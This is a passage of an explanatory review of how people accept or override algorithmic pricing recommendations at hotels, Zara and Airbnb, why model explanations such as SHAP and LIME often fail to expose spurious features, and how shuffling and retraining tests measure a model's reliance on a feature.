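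Managers copied large changes in the recommendation more often than small ones. When the recommendation had moved by more than 10%, 95% of price changes in the first group matched it exactly. This suggests that managers were not screening for implausible prices, since they would presumably have looked hardest at the biggest changes.

Garcia and colleagues think managers accepted recommendations because doing so took less effort than setting their own prices. Accepting took one click, while setting a different price meant opening another screen and typing it in. Most of these hotels were small family businesses where managers spent little of their week on pricing. A busy manager would leave a slightly outdated price alone, and once the gap was large enough to matter, accepting the recommendation was the quickest way to close it. The researchers estimate that managers often had access to very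 precise information about the right price but rarely took the time to use it.

When managers typed in their own price, they moved it by only 0.72% on average for each 1% change in the recommendation, as if they thought the company exaggerated its recommended changes. Garcia and colleagues argue that it did, because busy managers are more likely to act on a bigger change, and they estimate the exaggeration at about 20%. If that is right, managers knew that the recommendations went too far but mostly copied them anyway, presumably because correcting a price takes longer than accepting it.

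By the same estimates, the managers' decisions avoided only 1–3% of the profit loss that the hotels would have suffered by never changing their prices. Letting the algorithm decide would have avoided 4–36%. That comparison assumes the algorithm's information about the best price is sound. If its model had been wrong about the effect of price, managers would probably have clicked on its recommendations just as readily, and full automation would have introduced the wrong prices sooner.

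### Why a wrong price gets through

The simplest explanation is that the price looks normal, which is plausible but largely untested. People who saw how the two-feature model worked priced the invented apartment at $1.48 million, in a neighborhood where the apartments in the study sold for $1.2 million on average. That price isn't alarming unless you look at the floor plan. But the fourth apartment experiment flagged unusual apartments rather than unusual prices, and none of these studies varied how believable the recommended price was. The hotel managers tended to copy large changes, which suggests that even a surprising price may not get much scrutiny.

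People may also anchor on the recommended price, meaning they start from it and adjust too little. Anchoring may also lead home sellers to follow Zillow's estimates. In the first apartment experiment, everyone who had a model gave higher estimates for the two odd apartments than people without one, and the researchers suspected anchoring. But a shift toward the model's price doesn't show that people gave it too much weight, because a sensible person who thought the model was usually accurate would also have moved toward it.

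In a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, participants predicted whether students would pass a course, with advice from a model. The experimenters told them the model was 85% accurate and chose practice cases that matched that figure, but in the main test its accuracy was 58% in one experiment and about 60% in the other. Participants often followed its wrong advice, and Rastogi and colleagues attributed this to anchoring bias. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, replies that participants had good reason to trust the model and that using the information they had been given was not a bias.

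The same argument applies to a manager who has accepted a hundred good recommendations, because checking the next one takes time and usually finds no error. Participants in the apartment experiments had a similar reason to trust the model. It did well during practice, and the first three experiments showed the unusual apartments last. But every participant with a model saw the same track record, so the experiments don't show how much it contributed to their acceptance of the model's predictions.

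People don't need to see a good track record to rely on an algorithm. *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 311 students at the University of Osaka forecast stock prices from charts. They could buy advice from an algorithm, a group of professional analysts or a group of other students, without knowing how accurate it was. On average, they offered 5.0 points for the algorithm's forecast, 4.2 for the analysts' and 3.0 for the students'.

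Those who bought the algorithm's or the analysts' advice moved their forecasts about 80% of the way toward it, excluding the roughly 10% of cases in which people moved away from the advice or beyond it. Yet the algorithm was the least accurate of the three sources. People who received its forecasts improved by 0.07 points per question, while people in the same group who received none improved by 0.50 by trying again. Stock prices are very hard to forecast, so these students had little knowledge of their own to weigh against the advice, less than hotel managers have.

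The remaining explanation is that sellers never find out what they would have earned at a different price, so a bad recommendation doesn't damage the model's reputation. No one seems to have tested this directly with pricing staff. In a second experiment, Hanaki and colleagues gave participants frequent, detailed feedback on the quality of the advice and whether it had been worth the cost. Participants still overpaid, particularly for the algorithm. They responded mainly to improvements in their forecasts and less to whether those improvements covered the price of the advice. Hotel managers get much less feedback. More might help, but this result suggests it wouldn't be enough.

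### Staff and hosts who reject good advice

Users also reject good recommendations. At the fashion chain Zara, managers often rejected ones that would probably have made money. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied Zara's software for recommending price cuts in clearance sales. Zara expected managers to follow the software because their pay depended on revenue, and a 2008 pilot in two countries had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. In the winter sales of 2010, managers accepted 61.0% of its recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries with franchised stores.

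When managers overrode the software's recommendation, they usually chose a lower price, typically by making a further cut when it had recommended none. Before they had the software, they had cut prices whenever the stock looked likely to outlast the sale, and many apparently kept doing so. The software was designed to maximize revenue, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold. Each extra week the stock was expected to last raised the chance of an override by 2.3% in countries with Zara-owned stores.

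Managers in those countries also rejected more recommendations when they had more prices to set, while franchise managers rejected slightly fewer. Being busy therefore doesn't always make people accept what the software recommends. Busy people may do whatever takes the least thought, which for the hotel managers was pressing the accept button and for some Zara managers was following an old rule.

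Zara later changed the screen to show the revenue measure that the software was maximizing, but that alone had no significant effect. When the company added a reference point for judging the number, acceptance in franchise countries rose by 9.5 percentage points. Higher acceptance helps a company whose software gives good advice, but if the software had misestimated the effect of price on sales, the same change could have led managers to accept more bad prices.

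The pilot showed that the recommendations were good on average, but it didn't show that every rejected one was right. Some managers may have known something about local demand that the software didn't account for. Still, judging by the pattern of overrides, managers seem to have rejected recommendations more out of habit than because they had spotted errors.

Airbnb hosts have better reasons to reject a recommended price. The platform's Smart Pricing tool recommends nightly rates that hosts can follow or override. In *Pricing Frictions and Platform Remedies*, Huang (2021) estimated from San Francisco listings that only about 15% of hosts priced each night flexibly as demand changed. About half didn't adjust their prices at all as the date of a stay approached. Still, these hosts seem to have a lot to gain from an algorithm.

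But Smart Pricing is meant to maximize revenue, of which Airbnb takes a share, while hosts also bear the cost of each stay. Huang estimated that cost at $37 a night for the median listing, probably mostly for the host's time. The median price was $150. If bookings fall linearly as the price rises, the most profitable price is higher than the revenue-maximizing price by half the nightly cost, or about $18 for the median host. When Huang simulated a market in which Airbnb imposed revenue-maximizing prices on every host, most hosts made less money than when they set their own. Kim (2020) also found that using the algorithm often reduced hosts' profit.

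Other evidence is more favorable to the tool. Zhang, Mehta and colleagues (2021) used its introduction as a natural experiment to study the gap in daily revenue between white and Black hosts. According to Rotman Insights Hub's *Racial revenue gap narrowed with AirBnb pricing algorithm*, the tool narrowed the gap substantially, but only where Black hosts adopted it. This is consistent with the other two studies, because a host can earn more revenue but less profit once the extra work is counted.

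A host who overrides the tool because the price seems too low for the trouble may well be right, but has not found anything wrong with the model's features. Huang suggests that the platform determine how prices vary from night to night and the host set the general level. In his simulations, this came close to the results of a market where every host priced perfectly. The split would protect hosts from a platform whose goals differ from theirs, but they would still depend on the model to tell busy nights from quiet ones.

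### More overriding is not better detection

The share of recommendations people override is a poor measure of how well they check them, because people can wrongly reject a good price as well as wrongly accept a bad one. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations. Ninety are good, and each earns $50 more than the manager's own price would. The other ten are bad, and each earns $200 less.

| How the manager responds | Good ones rejected | Bad ones rejected | Gain over the manager's own prices |
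|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 90 | 0 of 10 | $2,500 |
| Overrides 30% at random | 27 of 90 | 3 of 10 | $1,750 |
| Overrides selectively | 9 of 90 | 6 of 10 | $3,250 |

The manager who overrides at random rejects twice as many recommendations as the selective one and does worst of the three. Random overriding would help only if the recommendations were worse on average than the manager's own prices. A company that only urges its staff to be more sceptical may get random overriding instead of the selective overriding it wanted.

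This seems to have happened in the study that Collins criticises. Its second experiment tried several ways of giving people more time to think. Whenever they followed less of the model's wrong advice, they also followed less of its right advice, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Collins thinks people more often adjust too much than too little, and cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The results for ordinary apartments fit that view, since participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

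The invented apartment is a rare example of people correcting a model selectively, where it was wrong. People who saw only the model's prediction moved further from it on that apartment than people who saw the model's workings, but not noticeably further on ordinary apartments. The researchers could observe this because they had built the error into the test. The hotel and Zara records show which recommendations managers rejected but not which ones were wrong, so we can't use them to judge how well managers were checking.

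Real managers have more at stake than online volunteers, but there is only weak evidence that higher stakes make people check advice more carefully. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a model that was often wrong. Some participants lost part of a bonus for each mistake, and they resisted wrong advice more often when a mistake cost 80 cents than when it cost 10 cents. But even at 80 cents they resisted it no better than people on a flat fee, and paying by results didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. The analysis covered only 85 people, and spotting fake reviews is a different task from pricing.

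## Do explanations of the model reveal the spurious feature?

In the apartment experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected its errors less than people who saw only its estimates. But a list of weights is a crude explanation, and a random forest or neural network has no such list. For those models, developers use separate software that explains one estimate at a time, usually with a feature attribution, which gives each feature a share of the credit.

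An attribution can confirm that a model relies on a feature someone already suspects. It helps much less when no one suspects the feature, and it can also assign importance to features the model ignores.

### How SHAP divides up an estimate

SHAP, one of the most common explanation methods, assigns each feature a share of the gap between the model's estimate for one item and its average estimate. It calculates these shares by adapting a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

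Suppose a valuation model's average estimate is $400,000, and it values one large home with many bathrooms at $520,000. SHAP divides the extra $120,000 between floor area and bathrooms. It first calculates the model's average estimate given only one of the two features, say $460,000 with floor area alone and $430,000 with bathrooms alone. It then adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average change it makes to the estimate.

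| Order | Credit to floor area | Credit to bathrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area first | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Bathrooms first | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Average (the SHAP values) | $75,000 | $45,000 |

The order matters because this model adds more to the price for a bathroom in a large home. Ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so real software uses a faster method or tries only a sample of the orders.

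LIME, another common method, makes small changes to the item, records the model's new estimates and fits a simple linear model to them. The linear model's weights show roughly how the estimate would change if a feature changed a little. SHAP compares the item with the average item, so a positive SHAP value doesn't mean that more of the feature would raise the estimate.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could cope with this difference. Participants saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture and had to say whether making it longer would raise its price. The prices came from a model trained on an invented formula, and the formula was different for each item. In some formulas the price rose with length up to a point and then fell, and in others it fell and then rose.

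Suppose length contributes −(length − 12)² to the price, so the price is highest at a length of 12. If lengths range evenly from 7 to 17, the average contribution is about −8.3. For a piece of length 13, the contribution is −1, so SHAP gives its length a credit of +7.3, yet extending the piece to 14 would lower the price by 3. A piece of length 11 gets the same credit, but extending it to 12 would raise the price by 1.

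People shown LIME's explanations answered correctly 69% of the time, compared with 41% for people shown SHAP's and 49% for people shown none. Guessing would be right about half the time. Each group had only 20 people, but LIME's lead was statistically significant, while the gap between SHAP and no explanation was not. Chen and colleagues also trained a program to answer the same questions. After 1,000 examples, it was right almost every time with LIME but only 65% of the time with SHAP, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the participants' trouble with SHAP.

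The formulas were designed to make the question hard, and most pricing models are probably less erratic than they are. But even in a simple linear model that gives bathrooms a positive weight, a home with fewer bathrooms than average gets a negative SHAP value for bathrooms.

### A correct explanation of a wrong model

LIME did well in the furniture task because the question was about the model. LIME doesn't explain buyers' behavior, which an owner planning a renovation needs to understand.

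In the worked example on home size, the model's estimate is 40 times recorded size plus 40 times bathrooms, in thousands of dollars. For a home of average recorded size with one extra unit of bathrooms, SHAP attributes $40,000 to bathrooms. LIME also gives $40,000 per unit. Both describe the model correctly, but the example's buyers pay nothing for a new bathroom.

The hotel's demand model has the same problem. An explanation would correctly show that a 10% higher price cuts the model's predicted bookings by about 17%, but actual bookings would fall by about 25%. The trade fairs that biased this estimate aren't in the records, so they can't appear in a list of features. Someone reading the list would see that price matters and that higher prices reduce bookings, which is what they would expect from a good model.

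Explanations are more useful when the feature clearly shouldn't be there. If a valuation model has access to the transfer tax, SHAP should give the tax a large share of the credit, and anyone who knows how the tax works will recognise the leak. A large share for the list price would similarly warn a lender that values unlisted homes. But the attribution doesn't show which features will be missing or misleading when the model is used, so the reader has to know that already.

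### Correlated features share the credit

To find what a model would estimate without the number of bathrooms, SHAP software substitutes many different bathroom counts and averages the results. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) distinguishes two ways to choose those counts. The interventional version draws them from all homes, and the observational version draws them only from homes that resemble the one being priced in the known features. The two versions agree if the features are independent, but they can differ here because the number of bathrooms is related to floor area.

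The table shows the results of applying both versions to the home with average recorded size and one extra unit of bathrooms. It also includes a model that uses only recorded size.

| Features the model uses | Version of SHAP | Credit to recorded size | Credit to bathrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and bathrooms | Interventional | $0 | $40,000 |
| Size and bathrooms | Observational | −$13,000 | $53,000 |
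| Size only | Interventional | $0 | $0 |
| Size only | Observational | −$22,000 | $22,000 |

In the last row, the observational version credits bathrooms with $22,000, even though the model does not use them, because homes with more bathrooms tend to have a larger recorded size. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) warns of the same pattern in lending models, where SHAP sometimes gives one of two correlated features a positive value and the other a negative one.

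The interventional version better shows which features the model relies on. However, it can create homes that don't exist, such as a studio with four bathrooms, and a flexible model's estimates for such homes may be meaningless.

Developers also rank features by their importance across all items. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines several measures based on how much a feature improves predictions. Marginal importance is the improvement from using the feature alone, and conditional importance is the improvement from adding it after all the others. Shapley importance averages the improvement over every order in which the features can be added, much as SHAP does. Here is what each measure would give for bathrooms in the home-size example, in percentage points of explained variance.

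| Error variance in recorded size | Model's weight on bathrooms | Marginal importance | Conditional importance | Shapley importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67 | 0 | 33 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 67 | 1 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 67 | 13 | 40 |
| 2 | 57 | 67 | 38 | 52 |

When size is recorded perfectly, the best model ignores the number of bathrooms, yet bathrooms account for a third of the total Shapley importance. These measures describe how well the number of bathrooms predicts the price, not how much the model relies on it. Conditional importance comes closer to measuring reliance, but it is almost zero in the second row, where the model still adds $15,000 per unit. Shuffling a feature or changing its value tests reliance more directly.

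Rankings can also change when a developer retrains the model. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are correlated, no ranking can at once be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. Equally accurate models can rely on different features when those features carry much the same information, as the ten LASSO models of home values did. A faithful ranking therefore has to order the features differently for each model.

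One example is a lending model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. If a lender retrains it 20 times, changing only the random seed, SHAP can rank income highest about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio highest the other half. A lender that has to tell a rejected applicant the main reason for the decision could give a different reason after each retraining.

In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68%. The problem is worst for the LASSO, which may drop one of two correlated features, and mildest for random forests. For boosted trees, their formula implies that if two equally useful features have a correlation of 0.7, the one the first tree happens to pick can get about twice as much credit as the other. Floor area and number of bathrooms were at least that closely correlated in the home sales from Denver, Jacksonville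 and Phoenix, although they are unlikely to be equally useful.

Their remedy is to train at least 25 models and average the SHAP values. Averaging reduced reversals to under 1% and shows interchangeable features as tied, which helps anyone who has to publish a ranking. But in the home-size example, every model trained on enough sales gives bathrooms a weight of 40, so the average would be stable and still give half the credit to a feature that buyers don't pay for.

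Explanations also depend on how developers prepare the data. Hwang, Pliatsika and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found that ordinary choices, such as putting ages into bands, can change a feature's apparent importance, and that a company could use this to hide discrimination. A pricing team that groups floor areas into bands could accidentally hide a feature's influence in the same way.

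### Looking for a signal nobody has named

These examples are easy to follow because the error is known in advance. A user checking a new model doesn't know whether it has one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested that situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by building the error into the model themselves.

The researchers trained image classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they added a signal to every image of one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To test whether a model relied on the signal, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the model switched its prediction to the class paired with the signal. They classified models that switched more than 85% of the time as flawed and those that switched less than 10% of the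 time as sound.

The study covered three kinds of explanation. Feature attributions highlighted the pixels that mattered most. Concept activation measured how strongly the model responded to a concept the user chose, such as a tag. The third kind ranked the training images by their influence on a prediction.

When the experimenters knew about the tag and tested images that contained it, the attributions usually highlighted it. They highlighted the blur much less reliably. When the test images lacked the spurious signal, none of the methods clearly showed that the model was flawed. The attributions also gave false alarms, often highlighting the tag even when the model was sound and did not use it.

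Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The table shows the median ratings for the flawed models.

| Explanation | People not told about possible signals | People told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 3 | 3 |
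| Concept activation | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people who had not been warned more hesitant, but no unwarned group clearly rejected the flawed models. Among people who had been warned, only those shown concept activation clearly rejected them. Warned people shown attributions gave sound models a median rating of 4 and flawed ones a 3, which is the right order but not a rejection. Those shown influential training images gave both a median of 3, and those given no explanation rated the flawed models higher than the sound ones, with medians of 4 and 3.

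Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human with a program and got a more hopeful result. For each of three signals, they trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models on pictures of simple shapes. The program was trained on explanations from 140 of these models, labelled as flawed or sound, and then classified explanations from the other 60. It was right 71–89% of the time, depending on the signal and the kind of explanation, compared with 50% for guessing.

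They also criticised the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used to compare attributions. In one of their tests, on a measure of how well an explanation highlighted a known signal, an ideal explanation scored 1.00 and one made of pure noise scored 0.97. This is a good reason to distrust small differences in those scores, but it doesn't affect the ratings that people gave.

The two studies are compatible because the program had advantages that people lacked. It could detect faint patterns across many explanations, while a person has to notice something odd in a few pictures. It had also learned from 140 models labeled with the correct answer. A person judging one model has no sound version to compare it with, and may not know what a sound one would look like.

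The second paper's title refers to "unknown" spurious correlations, but the experimenters trained a separate program for each signal. The training didn't identify the signal, but it included 70 models with that exact flaw. The result shows that explanations contain usable information, which is valuable, but it doesn't show that anyone can find a flaw they have never seen.

### From pictures to pricing tables

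Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results extend beyond images. Some of the difficulty should disappear with a pricing table, because each feature has a name and the explanation can list "bathrooms, +$40,000", so users don't have to notice a subtle blur in an image.

A hospital tag in an image is obviously irrelevant once someone notices it, but bathrooms, season and list price all sound like good reasons for a price. Pricing tables also have a worse problem than a blur, a confounder that isn't in the data at all. The need to know what to look for probably applies to pricing models too, since it comes from the user's lack of knowledge about the error rather than from the images.

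An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some evidence from tabular data. It used census records in which Kaur and colleagues had introduced an error for an earlier study. They had replaced the age of some people who earned more than $50,000 with the average, 38, so a model could learn that being exactly 38 is a sign of a high income. Participants saw plots of explanations for 1,000 people at a time and had to say whether the data contained an error.

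People who saw SHAP explanations were right 67% of the time, compared with 48% for LIME and 41% for people who saw only the model's predictions. This reverses the order in the furniture task, so neither method is better for every purpose. A program doing the same task with SHAP was right 63% of the time when it had one person's explanation and 100% of the time when it had 1,000. So a developer who plots thousands of explanations is much more likely to find an error like this than a homeowner who sees one.

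These participants had practised on 15 cases and learned which ones contained the error. In the original study, Kaur and colleagues asked 11 people to explore SHAP or a similar tool and suggest what might be wrong. Only four mentioned the altered ages. The numbers are small and the tasks differ, but the results fit the pattern in the image studies.

### Why a faulty explanation may not put people off

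People can also ignore a clear warning in an explanation. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 people to guess the ages of people in photographs with a model's help. All the predictions came from the same fairly accurate model, but the explanations differed. Some people saw which parts of the face the model had used, some saw an explanation from another model trained to rely on the background, and some saw random patches near the edge of the picture.

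Faulty explanations didn't significantly reduce trust, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close people's guesses were to the model's predictions. People rated the random explanations 4.7 out of 7 for being clear and reasonable, not far below the 5.4 for the genuine ones. One participant noticed that the model seemed bad at finding faces but followed it anyway because its age predictions sounded about right.

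That may have been sensible, because the predictions were good. People's average error was 10.0 years without the model's prediction and 8.4 with it. The study also couldn't rule out a moderate loss of trust from the random explanations. Still, a manager whose pricing software usually gives believable prices could easily react the same way to a strange explanation.

iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a more recent study in which 228 experienced evaluators reviewed innovation proposals with advice from an AI system. The advice led evaluators to pass up promising proposals that an expert panel had supported, and recommendations with explanations may have led to worse decisions than those without.

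*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people ignore explanations when checking them takes too much effort. In five studies with 731 participants, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer. In harder mazes, where an explanation saved more work, people given explanations accepted fewer wrong answers. Simpler explanations helped more, and so did higher pay for correct answers.

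A maze is a favourable case because anyone can trace the suggested path and see whether it hits a wall. Some pricing errors are similarly easy to check. If an explanation shows that a model added $700,000 for two extra bathrooms in a small apartment, a user can quickly reject the estimate. But a hotel manager can't check an elasticity of −2 from even a simple explanation, because that would require data on bookings at prices the hotel never charged.

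Users may find past sales easier to check than a list of how much each feature contributed to the predicted price. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 people thought aloud while they predicted incomes from a table and occupations from short biographies. Feature attributions increased their reliance on wrong predictions. They did better when they saw two similar cases, each with the model's prediction and the true answer. With these examples, they outperformed both the model and people working alone.

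*Comparables XAI* (2026) applies this idea to home valuation, which already uses the prices of similar homes. Some participants noticed that the model had undervalued all the comparable homes, so they raised their estimate for the home in question. Others only checked that the adjustments went in a sensible direction and accepted the price. The useful explanations included real sale prices, which an attribution leaves out. Those prices would reveal that a model overprices one-bedroom apartments with three bathrooms if similar apartments had sold, but they couldn't reveal an error that was also in the prices themselves.

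### People who don't ask for a reason

Some software explains its output only if the user asks. In *Explanation Seeking and Anomalous Recommendation Adherence*, Tracy Jenkin, Anton Ovchinnikov and their co-authors report an experiment on a fictional rental site. According to Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights*, 363 business students played the hosts.

The students learned that similar units had rented for $110 to $170 and chose a price. A human or AI adviser then recommended a higher or lower one, and the students could ask why before deciding. Only about half asked, and they were less likely to ask an AI adviser than a human one. The researchers suggest that people may see AI advisers as better with data but less able to give a reason they would understand.

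In one experiment, students were less willing to accept a recommendation to lower a price than one to raise it, though they were somewhat more willing to lower it if the advice came from AI. Asking for an explanation had little effect on whether they followed the advice, and many who asked kept their original price. All the recommendations would have raised expected revenue, so the experiment doesn't show whether an explanation would have exposed a bad price.

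People may skip an explanation even when it could reveal an improper feature. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers reviewing real requests for $10,000 loans. An AI system rated some borrowers as riskier than others. Participants often chose not to find out why, although the explanation could have shown whether race or gender had influenced the rating.

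## Which tests show that a model relies on a feature that does not drive the price?

A developer who doesn't trust an explanation can test the model directly by changing its inputs and seeing how its predicted prices change. These experiments measure how much the model relies on a feature, but they can't show whether the feature drives the price, because changing the model's inputs doesn't affect what buyers do. To show that a feature is spurious, the developer also needs evidence from outside the model, such as sales in a market where the feature and the real driver aren't correlated.

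We can compare the tests on the home-size example because we know that buyers there pay nothing for bathrooms. Price, in thousands of dollars, is 100 times true size. The model's estimate is 40X + 40B, where X is recorded size and B is bathrooms. Prices have a variance of 10,000 and the model's mean squared error is 2,000, so the model explains 80% of the variance.

### Changing one input

The simplest test is to add one unit of bathrooms to a home's record, leave everything else alone and run the model again.

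[40X + 40(B + 1)] − [40X + 40B] = 40

The estimate rises by $40,000. In a linear model, the change is the same for every home. In a random forest or a neural network it varies, so the developer has to repeat the test on many homes and check the spread as well as the average. The average could be zero even if the estimate rises for large homes and falls for small ones.

Large changes to a feature can create homes unlike any in the training records. One way to avoid this is a plot of accumulated local effects, which keeps the feature close to each home's real value. The developer sorts homes into narrow bands by the feature, such as floor areas of 1,000 to 1,100 square feet. The developer then uses the model to price each home at the bottom and top of its band, averages the differences within each band, and adds up the averages across bands. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted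 Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) uses these plots as the basis for a measure of importance.

The same idea can be applied to a recommended decision. In *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization*, Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2023) search for the smallest change in circumstances that would make a different decision better. In one example, software recommends a route across downtown Los Angeles at midday. Changing only the time from midday to morning makes the delivery company's usual route the best one.

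A retailer could use this method to find out whether, for example, the season alone led to a recommended discount. But the method uses past records to compare how both decisions would have turned out. That is reasonable for routes, since one van hardly affects the traffic, but a shop doesn't know what it would have sold last March at a price it didn't charge.

### Shuffling a feature

Shuffling, also called permutation importance, measures how much the model's accuracy depends on a feature. The developer takes a set of held-out homes, deals their bathroom counts out again at random, and runs the same model without retraining it. If B* is the count a home receives from another home, the error becomes

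100S − 40(S + e) − 40B* = 60S − 40e − 40B*

and the mean squared error is

60² × 1 + 40² × 0.5 + 40² × 1.5 = 3,600 + 800 + 2,400 = 6,800

The error has more than tripled, and the share of variance explained has dropped from 80% to 32%.

Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025) show in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* that shuffling a feature raises a linear model's mean squared error by twice the feature's squared weight times its variance, here 2 × 40² × 1.5 = 4,800. The formula doesn't involve the feature's correlation with other features, so shuffling correctly measures a linear model's reliance on bathrooms, however closely bathrooms track size.

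Flexible models are harder to test by shuffling. Borgonovo and colleagues note that shuffling records about people can produce retired children, or someone who finished high school before being born. Shuffling housing records can likewise produce impossible homes, as some versions of SHAP do. Some of the rise in error then comes from the model's arbitrary estimates for those homes rather than from how it uses the feature to price real ones.

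### Shuffling only among similar homes

To avoid creating records of impossible homes, the developer can swap bathroom counts only between homes that are alike in their other features. If the only other feature is recorded size, the developer could group homes by size and shuffle bathroom counts within each group. But few homes are alike in every other feature when there are many. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that the groups then have to be so broad that the shuffled records may still be unrealistic.

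Another version works without groups:

1. Predict each home's bathrooms from its other features. In the example, the prediction is X/1.5.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual count. The remainder has a variance of 0.83.
3. Shuffle the remainders among the homes and add each one to its new home's prediction.
4. Run the model on the new counts, again without retraining.

The error now rises by 2 × 40² × 0.83 = 2,667, to 4,667. Even this method can produce values outside the range of the data, such as a negative number of bathrooms. Borgonovo and colleagues first convert each feature's ranks to a bell-curve scale, shuffle the remainders on that scale and convert back, so every home's count stays within the range in the records. They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the real ones if the rescaled features follow a multivariate bell curve.

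Researchers disagree about whether ordinary shuffling or shuffling among similar items is biased. *TRIP* (2025) compares the two on simulated data and on data about the chemistry of wines. Ordinary shuffling gave correlated features much higher scores, which the paper considers inflated. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* argues instead that shuffling among similar items can badly understate the importance of correlated features.

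In the home-size example, 4,800 and 2,667 are both correct. Unrealistic records can't explain the gap, because a linear model applies the same coefficients to unusual homes as to any others. Ordinary shuffling measures all the use the model makes of bathrooms, while restricted shuffling measures only the part that recorded size doesn't predict. Someone looking for spurious features should probably start with ordinary shuffling, because a proxy overlaps with the thing it stands in for, and the restricted test leaves out that overlap.

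The restricted test can miss reliance completely. Suppose the size records are perfect, so X = S, but a developer trains the model with a penalty that favors many small weights over a few large ones, and the result is 80X + 20B. The model's error is −20u, where u is a home's surplus or shortage of bathrooms for its size, and its mean squared error is 200. Shuffling among homes of the same size replaces u with another home's u, so the mean squared error stays at 200, even though the model adds $20,000 for every unit of bathrooms. Ordinary shuffling would raise the mean squared error to 1,000.

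*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) presents a related property as a strength. The test can detect that a feature adds nothing to the prediction as long as either the pricing model or the prediction of that feature from the others is accurate. This helps a developer who is choosing features, but an auditor has to know what the finished model does, including where it fits badly.

### Retraining without the feature

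The developer can also delete bathrooms from the data, train a new model and compare the two on the same held-out homes. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) defines the score as the average loss of the new model minus the average loss of the old one. In the example, the new model's weight on recorded size is 100/1.5 = 66.7, and its mean squared error is

10,000 − 100²/1.5 = 3,333

The rise of 1,333 is half the rise from shuffling among similar homes. Retraining removes the information that only bathrooms supply, while shuffling removes it and adds an equal amount of noise. Apart from that factor of two, both tests measure the same thing in this example.

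Retraining is a weak test of the model already in use, because the retrained model can shift weight to other features. Bladen and colleagues separate a feature's importance to a given model from its importance to the prediction task, and show that retraining scores shrink as features become more correlated. They checked their formulas in simulations with 3 to 12 features and 20 to 2,000 records, and found them to be reasonable approximations for random forests too.

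The difference is clearest when the size records are nearly accurate. The table gives the mean squared error after each test for two levels of error in recorded size.

| Test | Size error variance 0.5 | Size error variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the model or data | 2,000 | 769 |
| Shuffle bathrooms | 6,800 | 1,479 |
| Shuffle among homes of similar recorded size | 4,667 | 1,049 |
| Retrain without bathrooms | 3,333 | 909 |
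| *Change in estimate from one more unit of bathrooms* | *$40,000* | *$15,000* |

In the right-hand column, shuffling nearly doubles the error, while retraining raises it by only 18%.

Still, retraining without a suspect feature shows how much accuracy the model loses. Here, explained variance falls by 1.4 percentage points, and the model no longer overvalues renovations by $15,000. When the loss is that small, the developer may not need to settle whether the feature is spurious. The remaining risk is that the retrained model relies on another proxy instead, such as the number of bedrooms.

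### A real driver would give the same results

These tests all show that the model relies on bathrooms, but not that bathrooms are spurious. To see why, we can imagine a different market in which buyers do pay for both features, at $40,000 for each unit of bathrooms or recorded size. The two features are related as before, and the rest of the price varies for unrelated reasons, with a variance of 2,000.

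The price then has a variance of 10,000 and a covariance of 100 with each feature, as in the original example. Least squares learns the same weights, so adding a unit of bathrooms raises the estimate by $40,000, and shuffling and retraining give the same errors. An owner who adds a unit of bathrooms gains $40,000 in this market and nothing in the original one, but no test on the model and its records can distinguish the two markets.

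*Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* (2025) relates both kinds of shuffling to causal effects. But an importance score measures a causal effect only if the features account for everything that affects both bathrooms and price. In the example they don't, because the model has only an inaccurate record of size.

### Comparing a second market

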